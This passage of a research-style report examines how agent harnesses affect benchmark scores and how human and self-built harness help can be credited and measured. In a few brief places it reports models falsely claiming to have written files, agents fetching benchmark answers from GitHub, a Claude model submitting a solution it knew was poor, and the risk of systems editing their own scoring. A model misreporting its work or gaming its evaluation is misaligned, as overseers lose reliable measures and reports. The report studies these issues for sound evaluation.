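Other studies also found that no harness is best for everything. In *A²E* (2026), the leading harness depended on both the task and the model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. It rated OpenCode the best single harness for its three models, although OpenCode had the largest deficit in Liu and Han's study.

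### Small gaps from single runs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% |

The largest gap between harnesses running the same model is 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. The paper's separate count of failures implies a gap of 10 points, because it lists slightly fewer solved tasks. The intervals for the other gaps all include zero. So the study does not establish that any of these harnesses solves more tasks than another, but with only 50 tasks it could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

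*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tested agents on 152 public tasks from professional work, such as preparing machining instructions or checking financial filings. With GPT-5.5 as the model, five harnesses fully solved between 19.1% and 24.0% of the tasks, a spread of 4.9 points. With Claude Opus 4.7, three harnesses' scores spanned 7.2 points. When the researchers kept the OpenClaw harness and changed the model, scores ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. They concluded that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the harness.

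Most of these scores come from single runs, and chance could account for all 4.9 points. If rerunning an agent changed 13% of the outcomes, as it did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, the highest and lowest scores from five runs of the same harness on 152 tasks would typically differ by almost 5 points. With three runs, the difference would be about 3.5 points, so the 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 are more likely to include a real effect of the harness.

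The ratio of three to one also depends on which models are included. The results table lists 14 (the text mentions 12), including several much weaker than the leaders. The scores of the five best models in OpenClaw span only 7.0 points, about as much as the scores across harnesses. The comparison also leaves out the largest harness gap in the table. GPT-5.4 solved 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, whereas the newer GPT-5.5 did slightly better in Codex. Either GPT-5.4 works poorly with Codex or something went wrong in that setup, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

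### Two opposite answers from the same method

Wang and colleagues ran the most complete of these experiments. Five open models attempted each of 107 medical tasks three times in each of five harnesses, a total of 8,025 attempts. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, screening patients for trials and handling insurance paperwork in a web browser.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, testing each combination of three models and three harnesses twice. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models, and their scores support this for the systems they tested.

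| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Applying the medical study's method to these averages gives almost the opposite split.

| Source of variation | Medical tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 58% | 3% |
| Harness | 12% | 88% |
| Interaction | 12% | 9% |
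| Chance | 18% | Not separated |

The choice of systems explains most of this difference. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, so the choice of model could make little difference to the results. Their harnesses ranged from a minimal one, which did not retry failed tool calls or shorten long conversations, to a full one, which checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. Their experiment therefore shows how much a well-built harness adds to a crude one. Wang and colleagues used finished products, including Claude Code and Codex, whose developers had already dealt with the most obvious failures, so their results show how much difference remains between products that people actually use.

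Zhang and colleagues also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals are weak evidence that a harness changes which model is better, because they depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts.

In the medical study, the harness mattered most for long patient histories, where it accounted for 25% of the variation, or 40% including the interaction. In clinical workflows such as trial screening, agents rarely succeeded, and chance accounted for 40% of the variation.

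On the calculation and patient-history tasks, harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave any answer. That rate varied by as much as 54 points between harnesses. For example, one model in a harness called ZeroClaw ran out of time on 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks, so a low score there is weak evidence about whether the model could do the calculations. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

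### Where gaps of 30 points or more come from

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in more than 21,000 attempts. On three of the benchmarks, it compared a harness that earlier researchers had built for the task with a "generalist" harness that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The task-specific harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs, and in 9 of 12 on a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research.

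Zhang and colleagues list some of the leaderboard's gaps for the software repairs and compare them with gaps found elsewhere. The table also includes two cases from other researchers.

| What changed | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 moves from the generalist harness to SWE-agent | 12% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the same move | 34% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 moves from a standard harness to Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% |
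| One coding harness gets a full connection to the benchmark instead of a minimal one | 19.1% | 73.4% |
| A small Gemma model moves from the best rival harness to Mingbird | 27.1% | 82.1% |

The leaderboard's largest gap, for OpenAI's o4-mini, was nearly 48 points. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten reruns of the same system on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Reruns on only 50 tasks would differ more, but chance would hardly ever produce gaps of 34 or 48 points.

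A weak baseline better explains the leaderboard's gaps. SWE-agent, which has a command interface designed for editing code, scored 34 points higher than the generalist harness, which had only general-purpose tools. That gap probably reflects the quality of one early generalist harness with the models of 2025, rather than a general penalty for avoiding task-specific tools. Mini-SWE-agent's only tool, a command line, is also general-purpose, and with newer models it matched Claude Code. Liu and Han also used mini-SWE-agent on spreadsheets and data analysis, with one model, and found no consistent disadvantage.

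The two SWE-bench Pro scores come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, so the limits on time, steps or cost may have changed along with the harness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public results like these cannot isolate the cause. In Liu and Han's controlled test, Claude Opus 5.5 gained only about 2 points from Claude Code, though that was a newer model on an easier benchmark. Claude Code may well account for part of the 9.5 points.

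The jump from 19.1% to 73.4% is a measurement fault. Liu and Han take it from a comparison of five harnesses whose scores spanned 27.4 points. The model and harness stayed the same, and the only change was to the adapter, the software that passes tasks to the harness and collects its answers. Anyone who had used the minimal adapter would have wrongly blamed the harness for the low score. Liu and Han also cite a spread of 23.8 points across six harnesses from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), but the adapters would need to be checked to know how much of that spread comes from the harnesses.

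Faults can raise scores as well as lower them. Kapoor and colleagues found that the official harness for an airline customer-service benchmark contained test examples in its prompt, and they threw out its results. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off network access. Otherwise, a harness with a better web tool could have scored higher by finding more of the answers.

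The Gemma result is at least partly a real effect. Wang and Huang (2026) built Mingbird, a harness for models small enough to run on a laptop. These models often stop early or report that they have written a file when they haven't, so Mingbird checks the working folder and doesn't let the model finish until the files are there. Across four models and 18 tasks, it scored 0.886 out of 1, against 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 for three other harnesses.

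Wang and Huang designed both Mingbird and the tasks, and the harnesses they compared it with were weak. One of them failed to get a model to use any tools in 21 of its 72 attempts. The other harnesses were also built for large models. Wang and Huang got better evidence by switching off five of Mingbird's six completion checks on 18 tasks that had played no part in its design. The score fell by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instructions in the prompt did not make up for the missing checks, so a small model seems to need the harness to enforce them.

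### Simple loops against commercial coding agents

METR's main measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when an agent succeeds at it 50% of the time. Critics suspected that METR underestimated models by testing them in its own harnesses, since AI companies put so much work into theirs. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two kinds of harness directly.

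METR compared its ReAct harness with Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.5, and its Triframe harness with Codex using GPT-5. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before it carries out the best one. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each harness would score higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference is not significant.

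These results cannot rule out a modest advantage for either side. METR had also matched each model with whichever of its own two harnesses seemed to suit it better in preliminary measurements, so the commercial products were not compared with a randomly chosen harness. But METR did check two other explanations. It rescored some correct answers that the scoring software had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks, and it gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result.

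The commercial harnesses may have done no better because their developers built them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may tend not to reopen items it has already marked as done. If so, extra structure in a harness can hinder an agent that works alone.

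A harness can also greatly change the cost without changing the score. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model, and less than 10% more with another. Claude Code's long instructions were the main expense in some cases. In others, the simple harness used the most tokens because the model took more steps and each step sent the whole history again.

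Vats and Golev report a far larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in how tokens were counted. Goose's total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, less than mini-SWE-agent sends in instructions alone, so the total seems to leave out much of the text that Goose sent repeatedly. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the possible causes, but they consider the 40-fold ratio sound.

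### What did the Pokémon players need?

Public streams of language models playing Pokémon have shown many people what a harness can supply. In February 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the screen image, a set of controls and a place to keep notes, and the model won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. The older Claude 3 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game. Its harness, built by the independent engineer Joel Zhang, helped it much more. The harness read the game's internal memory and passed the contents to the model as text, because Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy screen. It also kept a map of the places the player had explored, and it let Gemini call another copy of itself that had instructions for finding routes. Zhang warned viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark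 or compare it directly with Claude's.

The map preserved what the player had discovered, much like the retained reasoning in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 experiment. The text from the game's memory replaced a skill that human players need and the model lacked, recognising things like doors and trees by sight. The route-finding instructions supplied a method that the model might not have thought of. Joel Zhang also changed the harness during the first run as he saw where Gemini got stuck. That run took about 800 hours, and a second run with the same model and the finished harness took about half as long.

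OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in about 6,500 steps in August 2025, while the older o3 took about 18,000. Both models had a map and data from the game's memory, so the improvement does not show that GPT-5 could have finished without them. Testers have to remove these aids to find out which ones a model no longer needs.

Liu and Han tested how changes to Claude Code affected Claude Opus 5's results. They removed the tools for editing files, then the command line, and then replaced the whole harness with a version from a year earlier. After each change, the model's score on the hardest 45 tasks stayed within one task of the original results. The model could work around a missing tool as long as it had another way to change the files.

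Wang and colleagues removed features from a small harness of their own and found that weaker models still depended on some of them. Without compaction, the automatic summary of a long conversation, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because 67 of 72 attempts exceeded the input limit. The researchers had set that limit at about 65,000 tokens. The commercial harnesses allowed more, and summaries were needed in only 2% to 5% of attempts. Removing the feature that kept a written plan in view cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on the browser tasks from 0.18 to about zero but made no difference to Qwen's.

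## Who gets the credit when a model writes its own harness?

People wrote most of the harnesses in those comparisons, but models can now do much of this work. A program has a model rewrite a prompt or some harness code, tests the result and keeps it if the score goes up. This saves a lot of human labour, but the harness may contain as much information about the test as one an engineer wrote.

### The search loop

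DSPy, which Omar Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system of this kind. A programmer divides a job into steps, describes each step's inputs and outputs, and supplies example tasks and a way to score the results. DSPy runs the program on the examples and puts records of successful runs into the prompts as demonstrations. It can try several sets of demonstrations and keep the best. DSPy therefore writes parts of the prompts, but the programmer still chooses the steps.

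Newer systems can rewrite the whole harness. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, looks through a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every harness so far.
2. It works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes new ones.
3. The system runs each new harness on a set of search tasks, using a model whose weights never change.
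4. It saves the new code, scores and logs in the folder, and the loop starts again.

A typical run takes a few hours and tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. The search depended heavily on the logs. On text classification, the median harness scored 50.0% on the search tasks when the agent could read the logs, but only 34.6% when it saw just the code and scores. Adding short summaries of the logs to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9%.

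### Does the harness work on other tasks?

Lee and colleagues compared the harnesses from their search with hand-designed ones.

| Tasks used for the final score | Hand-designed harness | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the three text datasets used in the search | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Nine other text datasets | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| 200 new Olympiad-level maths problems | 37.5% | 38.8% |
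| TerminalBench-2, the same 89 tasks used in the search | 74.7% | 76.4% |

On text classification, the lead shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9 when the datasets were new, and all of the remaining lead came from three of the nine datasets. The maths harness finds relevant examples in a collection of more than 500,000 solved problems. It raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, but an ordinary keyword search of the same collection raised it by 3.4. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks, but it was much smaller than the headline gains.

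TerminalBench-2 is a set of difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The 1.7-point lead there amounts to about one and a half tasks, and it was measured on the same tasks that guided the search. Lee and colleagues defend this by pointing out that other developers already tune their harnesses on this benchmark by hand, and that it is too small to split into separate search and test sets. They also checked the code for text copied from the tasks.

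In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did split a corrected version of the benchmark, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final score. With a similar search system called AHE, the chosen harness gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, gained nothing with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini, for an average change of about zero. However, a test on 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points, and the search was limited to five rounds.

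The search also uses attempts that could have gone into solving the tasks. With the starting harness, the three models solved an average of 67.6% of all 89 tasks in one attempt. Over five rounds of harness search, they solved 79.0% at least once. But with five attempts using the starting harness, they solved 82.0% at least once, so the extra attempts could explain the whole improvement.

### Harnesses built during a game

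Wang and colleagues got very different results when they let models revise their own harness while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They started from a stripped-down version of VISTA, a hand-designed harness, and allowed 2,000 moves.

| What the model could change during play | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3% | 21.1% |
| Its memory | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| Its memory, skills, tools and other parts of the harness | 77.5% | 38.2% |

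The models wrote tools for tasks such as comparing consecutive frames. On the game TR87, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8% to 100% when it could change the full harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that revising the harness helps more on the games because the games leave more room for improvement, require more adaptation and give more detailed feedback. On the command-line tasks, a very simple harness was often enough. Timing may also matter, since in the games each model built tools for the problem it was working on. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

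In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes another system that builds its tools during play. The model can edit four parts of its harness: instructions, memory, reusable programs called skills, and subagents that handle smaller jobs separately. At regular intervals, a separate model call rereads the record of play and revises all four parts without restarting the game.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games for $774. An agent called Hermes, using the same model, scored 8.25% for $5,674. Hermes completed more levels (70 against 64), but on the levels it completed it averaged 15.3 times as many moves as the human baseline, while Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times as many. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's moves. Hermes also wrote useful programs, but it seldom saved them and often had to write similar ones again.

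The difference in cost is partly due to the stopping rules. Continual Harness stopped playing a game once it had used five times the human baseline on a level or spent $100, whereas Hermes could continue for 10,000 moves. The different rules hardly affect the scores, because levels that take so many moves earn almost nothing.

Karten and his colleagues also adjusted the system for ARC-AGI-3. They preserved more of the model's reasoning between moves, added a revision whenever the player lost or finished a level, and had the model rate its confidence in each memory from 1 to 5. These changes contain no information about the rules of any game, but people made them with this benchmark in mind.

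### What did AVO build?

People designed the harness for NVIDIA's AVO, which scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, although it can look like another system that built its own. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) first used the system to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models, on NVIDIA's chips. They supplied a general coding agent, chip manuals, existing code, a program that measured speed and correctness, and a supervisor that suggested new directions when progress stalled. In seven days, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions of the chip code. The final version was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's expert-written code.

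For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA's researchers connected the same agent to the games through a new interface that borrowed ideas from VISTA. The agent had to discover the rules itself, and it completed all 183 levels in 6,624 moves. VISTA had already completed the same levels with the same model in 7,542 moves, so finishing them did not require AVO's particular design.

NVIDIA warns against treating the gap between this result and Opus 5's official score as a measure of AVO's contribution, because the reasoning settings and test conditions also differed. The result shows that an agent built for programming can play unfamiliar games, given a suitable interface, but not how well AVO would do on the hidden games.

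| System | What people designed | What the system built |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | The search tasks, the loop and some of the starting harnesses | New harness code for another model to use |
| Continual Harness | The four editable parts and the process for revising them | Instructions, memories, skills and subagents for each game |
| AVO on ARC-AGI-3 | The agent, its memory system, the supervisor and the game interface | Its own account of each game's rules, and its plans |

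### What people still decide

People still choose the scoring function in all these loops, and it has a large influence because the search keeps whatever scores well. Chen and colleagues scored any program zero if it produced wrong answers, however fast it was. Without that rule, the agent could have scored well with fast but wrong code.

People also choose the tasks used for development and the parts of the harness that the system may change. DSPy, for example, cannot add a tool to a program if it is only allowed to change the prompts. Budgets and stopping rules matter too, because a longer search is more likely both to find a real improvement and to pick a harness that scored well by chance.

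A model could make some of these decisions itself. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains one model both to solve tasks and to edit harnesses, including the software that evaluates its answers. But a system that controls its own scoring could raise its score without getting better, so someone outside that process still has to set the final test.

### Exam notes or exam preparation?

A student who draws up a table of formulas during an exam and uses it to answer the remaining questions would normally get full credit, because making the table was part of the student's work. GPT-6 Astra seems to deserve the same credit for the maze solver it wrote for an ARC-AGI-3 game. In Chollet's terms, a tool that a system makes after seeing a task is part of the skill program the system produces, so the tool shouldn't count as a prior.

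This argument holds only if the model that wrote the harness is part of the system being tested. In the text experiments, Claude wrote the harness and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, used it, which is more like one student writing notes for another. The result is evidence about the two models together, so GPT-OSS-120B should not get sole credit for it.

Searching for a harness on the test's own public tasks, however, is preparation whether a person or a machine does it. The ARC Prize Foundation already discounts harnesses configured by "someone with knowledge of the public environments". A model that has repeatedly played those public games has the same knowledge, so the harnesses it writes should be discounted too.

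Automatic search can also put more information about a test into a harness than trying out prompts does. Choosing the best of 60 finished harnesses adds at most about six bits of information about the test. But Meta-Harness's agent also reads the test logs, which can contain up to 10 million tokens for a single harness. Much of that text concerns the model's general mistakes, but some describes the tasks, and the agent can write what it learns into the next harness.

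### The first-contact test

Two questions help distinguish tools made during an exam from preparation for it. Did the system build the tool only after first encountering the scored task? And does the reported result include the resources used to build it?

The TerminalBench-2 search shows why both questions are necessary. The system did build its harness after encountering the tasks, but it then attempted the same tasks again for the final score. Testing 60 harnesses once each on 89 tasks would take 5,340 attempts, but the final score would reflect only the 89 attempts in a single final run.

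Continual Harness comes closer to passing. It builds its skills during a single run of each game, and the moves it makes while exploring count against its score. The score leaves out reasoning and tool calls, but the $774 bill covers more of this work. ARC Prize reports costs at retail prices alongside its official scores, which is useful for the same reason.

A model's first recorded attempt at a public game may not be its first exposure to that game, because its developers may have trained it on that game. The harness's designers may also have studied the game. The results for Continual Harness, AVO and the revised VISTA harness all come from public games, so they would need confirmation on hidden games.

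A long series of tasks makes first contact harder to define. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that revises its stored lessons after each task, without a separate practice set. By the hundredth task, the harness contains lessons from the previous 99. These lessons count as experience, and the average score over the whole series includes the early failures that produced them. A score based only on the last ten tasks would leave those failures out.

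Developers can also train a model in advance to build harnesses, as in *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which tests the model partly on families of tasks left out of training. The ability to improve harnesses is then a prior, but the model makes the particular changes after it is given tasks from a new family. It still relies on graded feedback from development tasks to make those changes, and an evaluator should also count this feedback as help.

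### When harness ideas move into the model

The distinction between a self-made harness and the model that made it may not last. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best harness ideas will end up inside commercial models, citing step-by-step reasoning as an example. In 2022 researchers showed that models solved more problems when the prompt contained worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. OpenAI later trained o1 to reason at length without such a prompt.

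The ARC Prize Foundation simplifies this history. It credits the original idea to DeepMind, but the best-known paper came from Google Brain, then a separate laboratory. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to make the reasoning more effective, rather than just copying a prompt into a model. The example still shows that a technique can begin outside a model and later become part of its normal behaviour.

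ARC Prize (2025) made a similar prediction about harnesses that repeatedly check and revise an answer. One such harness, built by the company Poetiq, had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Within a year, the best models passed 90%. ARC Prize tests models on these puzzles without an agent harness, so the rise fits the prediction. Training on similar puzzles could also explain it.

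Pokémon is another example. GPT-5 had a map and data from the game's memory, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a harness that supplied only images. The newer model apparently didn't need people to translate the screen into text. Better training on images may have contributed more to this change than any idea from the earlier harnesses.

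Some features are already hard to classify as part of the model or part of the harness. Retained reasoning and compaction run as software on OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI also trains its models to work with them. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model may use tools that outside testers cannot see. A rule that bans harnesses would therefore exclude a loop that an independent team runs on its own computers, but might allow the same loop if the model's developer ran it on its servers.

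The first-contact test avoids some of this difficulty, because it depends on when information about the task entered the system and how much effort that took, regardless of where the system stores it. But both become harder to check as more of the harness moves into the model. Lee and colleagues point out that anyone can read a harness's code and find a hard-coded answer, but the same kind of overfitting is much harder to see in a model's weights.

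## Can human effort be measured and reported?

Human help is harder to see once it has moved from a harness into a model's weights, so evaluators would do better to record it when developers add it. They could record how much the help cost, how much information about the test it contained, or how much it raised the score. The same help can be large by one of these measures and tiny by another, and developers can improve their figures on any of them without building a more general system.

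### Costs beyond performance

*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists eight resources that AI systems use: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation, computation, network facilities and time. Human manipulation covers most direct human work, such as teaching a robot. A user who can price every resource can subtract the total cost from the value of the system's performance and compare systems by a single number. But a start-up and a large company would value computing power very differently, so the paper also compares systems on several dimensions at once.

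A system is on the Pareto surface if no other system is at least as good on every dimension and better on one. Suppose one system scores 80% after 100 hours of human work, another 75% after 10 hours, and a third 70% after 50. The 70% system is off the surface because the 75% system scores higher and took less work. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count any extension of the surface as progress, as long as some user would want a system there. They also value some systems slightly below the surface, such as those that take a very different approach and may later overtake the leaders.

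Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared five systems from the AlphaGo family on playing strength, computing power and human manipulation. The version that beat Fan Hui was off the Pareto surface because AlphaGo Zero played better, used less computing power and learned from no human games. The version that beat Lee Sedol was also weaker than AlphaGo Zero and had learned from human games, so it must have stayed on the surface because its estimated computing power was lower. AlphaZero was off the surface, which did not include generality as a dimension, but the researchers still considered it a breakthrough because it could master several games.

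Martínez-Plumed and colleagues measured manipulation by the Elo rating of the players a system had learned from. This is a poor measure of human help, since a program that studied ten games by a champion would appear to have had more help than one that studied 160,000 games by strong amateurs. It also ignores hand-made inputs such as AlphaGo's ladder detector. They left knowledge of Go out of the comparison because some of the papers gave too little information about it.

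A second case study, of 20 entries from research on Atari games, had even less information to work with. Almost none of the papers mentioned human manipulation, so the study compared only scores and computing power, and it often had to estimate computing power roughly. The surface included variants of a system called Reactor, an evolutionary method and a simple linear one. The study shows that researchers at first paid little attention to computing power and later cared more about efficiency, but it doesn't show how much people helped.

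Adding dimensions makes progress easier to claim. If how 20 systems ranked on one dimension were unrelated to how they ranked on the others, about four would be on the surface for performance and one cost, and about 19 would be on it for performance and all eight costs. Developers can also shift a cost to a resource that nobody reports. An expert's knowledge can go into code or into labelled data, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between knowledge and data is unclear.

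### Hours for each new domain

The same paper separates the cost of creating a system from the cost of adapting it to each use:

total cost = system cost + sum of the costs of each application

Early speech recognition programs needed extra hours of customisation for every user, while later ones worked for new users without it. As the number of users grows, the initial effort adds less to the average effort per user.

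Suppose system X takes 500 hours of human work to set up and none after that, while system Y takes 20 hours to set up and another 40 for each domain.

| Number of domains | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 hours | 60 hours |
| 5 | 500 hours | 220 hours |
| 12 | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| 50 | 500 hours | 2,020 hours |

Y takes less work than X below 12 domains and more above 12. A firm with five domains should probably choose Y, but only the work of adding a domain is relevant to generality, and that is zero hours for X and 40 for Y. The initial 500 hours could have gone into tools that help with every domain.

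The hours could also have gone into preparing for particular domains. If X's developers expected 12 domains and spent about 42 hours on each, they did the work of adapting the system in advance. An evaluator can detect this only by choosing the domains after the developers have finished. The evaluator also has to define what counts as a domain, because a developer could otherwise count ten similar accounting programs as ten domains and report very little effort for the last nine.

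Work can also shift to people whose hours nobody counts. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of automated call centres, which reduced companies' labour costs but took up more of their customers' time. An AI vendor could likewise have customers write the instructions and correct the early mistakes. Having a model write the harness reduces the human hours, but the harness may still contain just as much information about the test.

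### How many bits of the test are in the harness?

Description length directly measures the information in the test-specific part of a harness, as the number of bits needed to write that part down. It resembles the measure of priors in Chollet's formula. An evaluator could estimate it by compressing a general-purpose harness with and without the test-specific additions and taking the difference in size. Anything in the additions that repeats the general code adds very little to the compressed size.

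Evaluators should count shared code only once. If a developer covers ten domains with a shared 50-kilobyte toolkit and a separate 2-kilobyte file for each domain, counting the toolkit in every domain gives 10 × 52 = 520 kilobytes, while counting it once gives 50 + 10 × 2 = 70. The larger figure would make a developer who reused a tool in more domains appear to have supplied more human knowledge, even though reuse is a sign that the tool is general. As with hours, the relevant figure for generality is the amount added for one more domain, here 2 kilobytes.

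The total size of a harness is a poor guide to how much task-specific help it contains. AVO completed all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in 6,624 moves. Each move is one of at most 4,102 possible key presses, undos and clicks, which takes about 12 bits to record, so a complete list of winning moves would fit in 10 kilobytes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions are much larger, at about 16,600 tokens or roughly 66 kilobytes of text, but contain no information about how to win these games.

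A small amount of test-specific content can still be very helpful. For example, the hint "match the shape in the corner, then walk to the exit" is only about 50 bytes long. Description length therefore limits how much information about a test a harness can contain, but does not measure how much that information helps.

Developers could hide test-specific content in the shared toolkit, but an evaluator can prevent this by using a version of the toolkit from before the test existed. Hiding it in the model's weights is harder to prevent. The estimate also depends on the compression program, which may miss patterns that a better one would find.

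### Freezing the system and changing the domain

An evaluator can test how a harness performs in a new domain instead of interpreting its contents. In a frozen-transfer test, the model, harness and settings stay fixed while the evaluator gives the system tasks from a new domain and reports how far its score drops. The comparison of three invented puzzle-solving systems was this kind of test.

Part of a drop may come from harder tasks. Running the same model in a simple harness on both domains helps to separate this from the loss of test-specific help, as in this invented case:

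| | Original domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 40% | 30% |
| Engineered harness | 80% | 38% |
| Gain from engineering | 40 points | 8 points |

The engineered system's score drops by 42 points in the new domain, but the simple system's score also drops by 10, even though it has no engineering to lose. Of the 40 points gained from engineering, 8 carry over, or a fifth. Such estimates need many tasks. With 100 tasks in the new domain and independent errors, the standard error of the 8-point gain is almost 7 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points.

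A developer can make the drop in score between the old and new domains look small by choosing a new domain that closely resembles the old one, or by quietly preparing for both. A weak system can also look very general, because a system that scores 5% in every domain has no drop. Evaluators should therefore choose the new domain themselves and report both scores as well as the difference.

### Compute-equivalent gain

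A gain of 8 points on one test may be harder to achieve than 40 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements that people make after a model's initial training, including prompts, tools, harnesses and fine-tuning. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training computation would have produced the same improvement. It takes four steps to calculate:

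1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the new performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one experiment on school maths problems, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 candidate solutions to each problem, and a verifier, a model trained to judge answers, picked the best one. Together they outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

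Davidson and colleagues estimated from published results that most of the improvements they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. The researchers did not estimate the cost of human labour, which can be much larger than the computing cost suggests. In one experiment, people judged every step of the solutions used to train a verifier, which raised its performance by 8 points. A 200-fold increase in computation had raised performance by 20 points, so the compute-equivalent gain was about 200^(8/20), or 8. The extra training took about 0.001% of the original computation, but people had to supply 800,000 labels, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

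The choice of test can greatly change the result. Google created Minerva by fine-tuning a language model on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text, and Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains on four tests. With majority voting, the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

| Test | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
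| GSM8K (school maths) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths questions) | 5 | 12 |
| OCWCourses (university courses) | 67 | 2,400 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausible. They warn that a large gain may mean only that more training computation barely helps on that test, so a developer could make a modest improvement look very large by choosing such a test. The unit often doesn't work at all for agents. If a model cannot open a file without a harness, no amount of extra training computation will let it do so, so there is no C′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing different harnesses with one another instead.

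Controlled experiments can remove some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes using a small version of the language model GPT-2 to measure the gain from better training methods, although the results may not hold for much larger models. Computation has also become a less meaningful unit. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining once accounted for 90–99% of training computation and was a reasonable guide to a model's abilities, but developers now rely heavily on other kinds of training.

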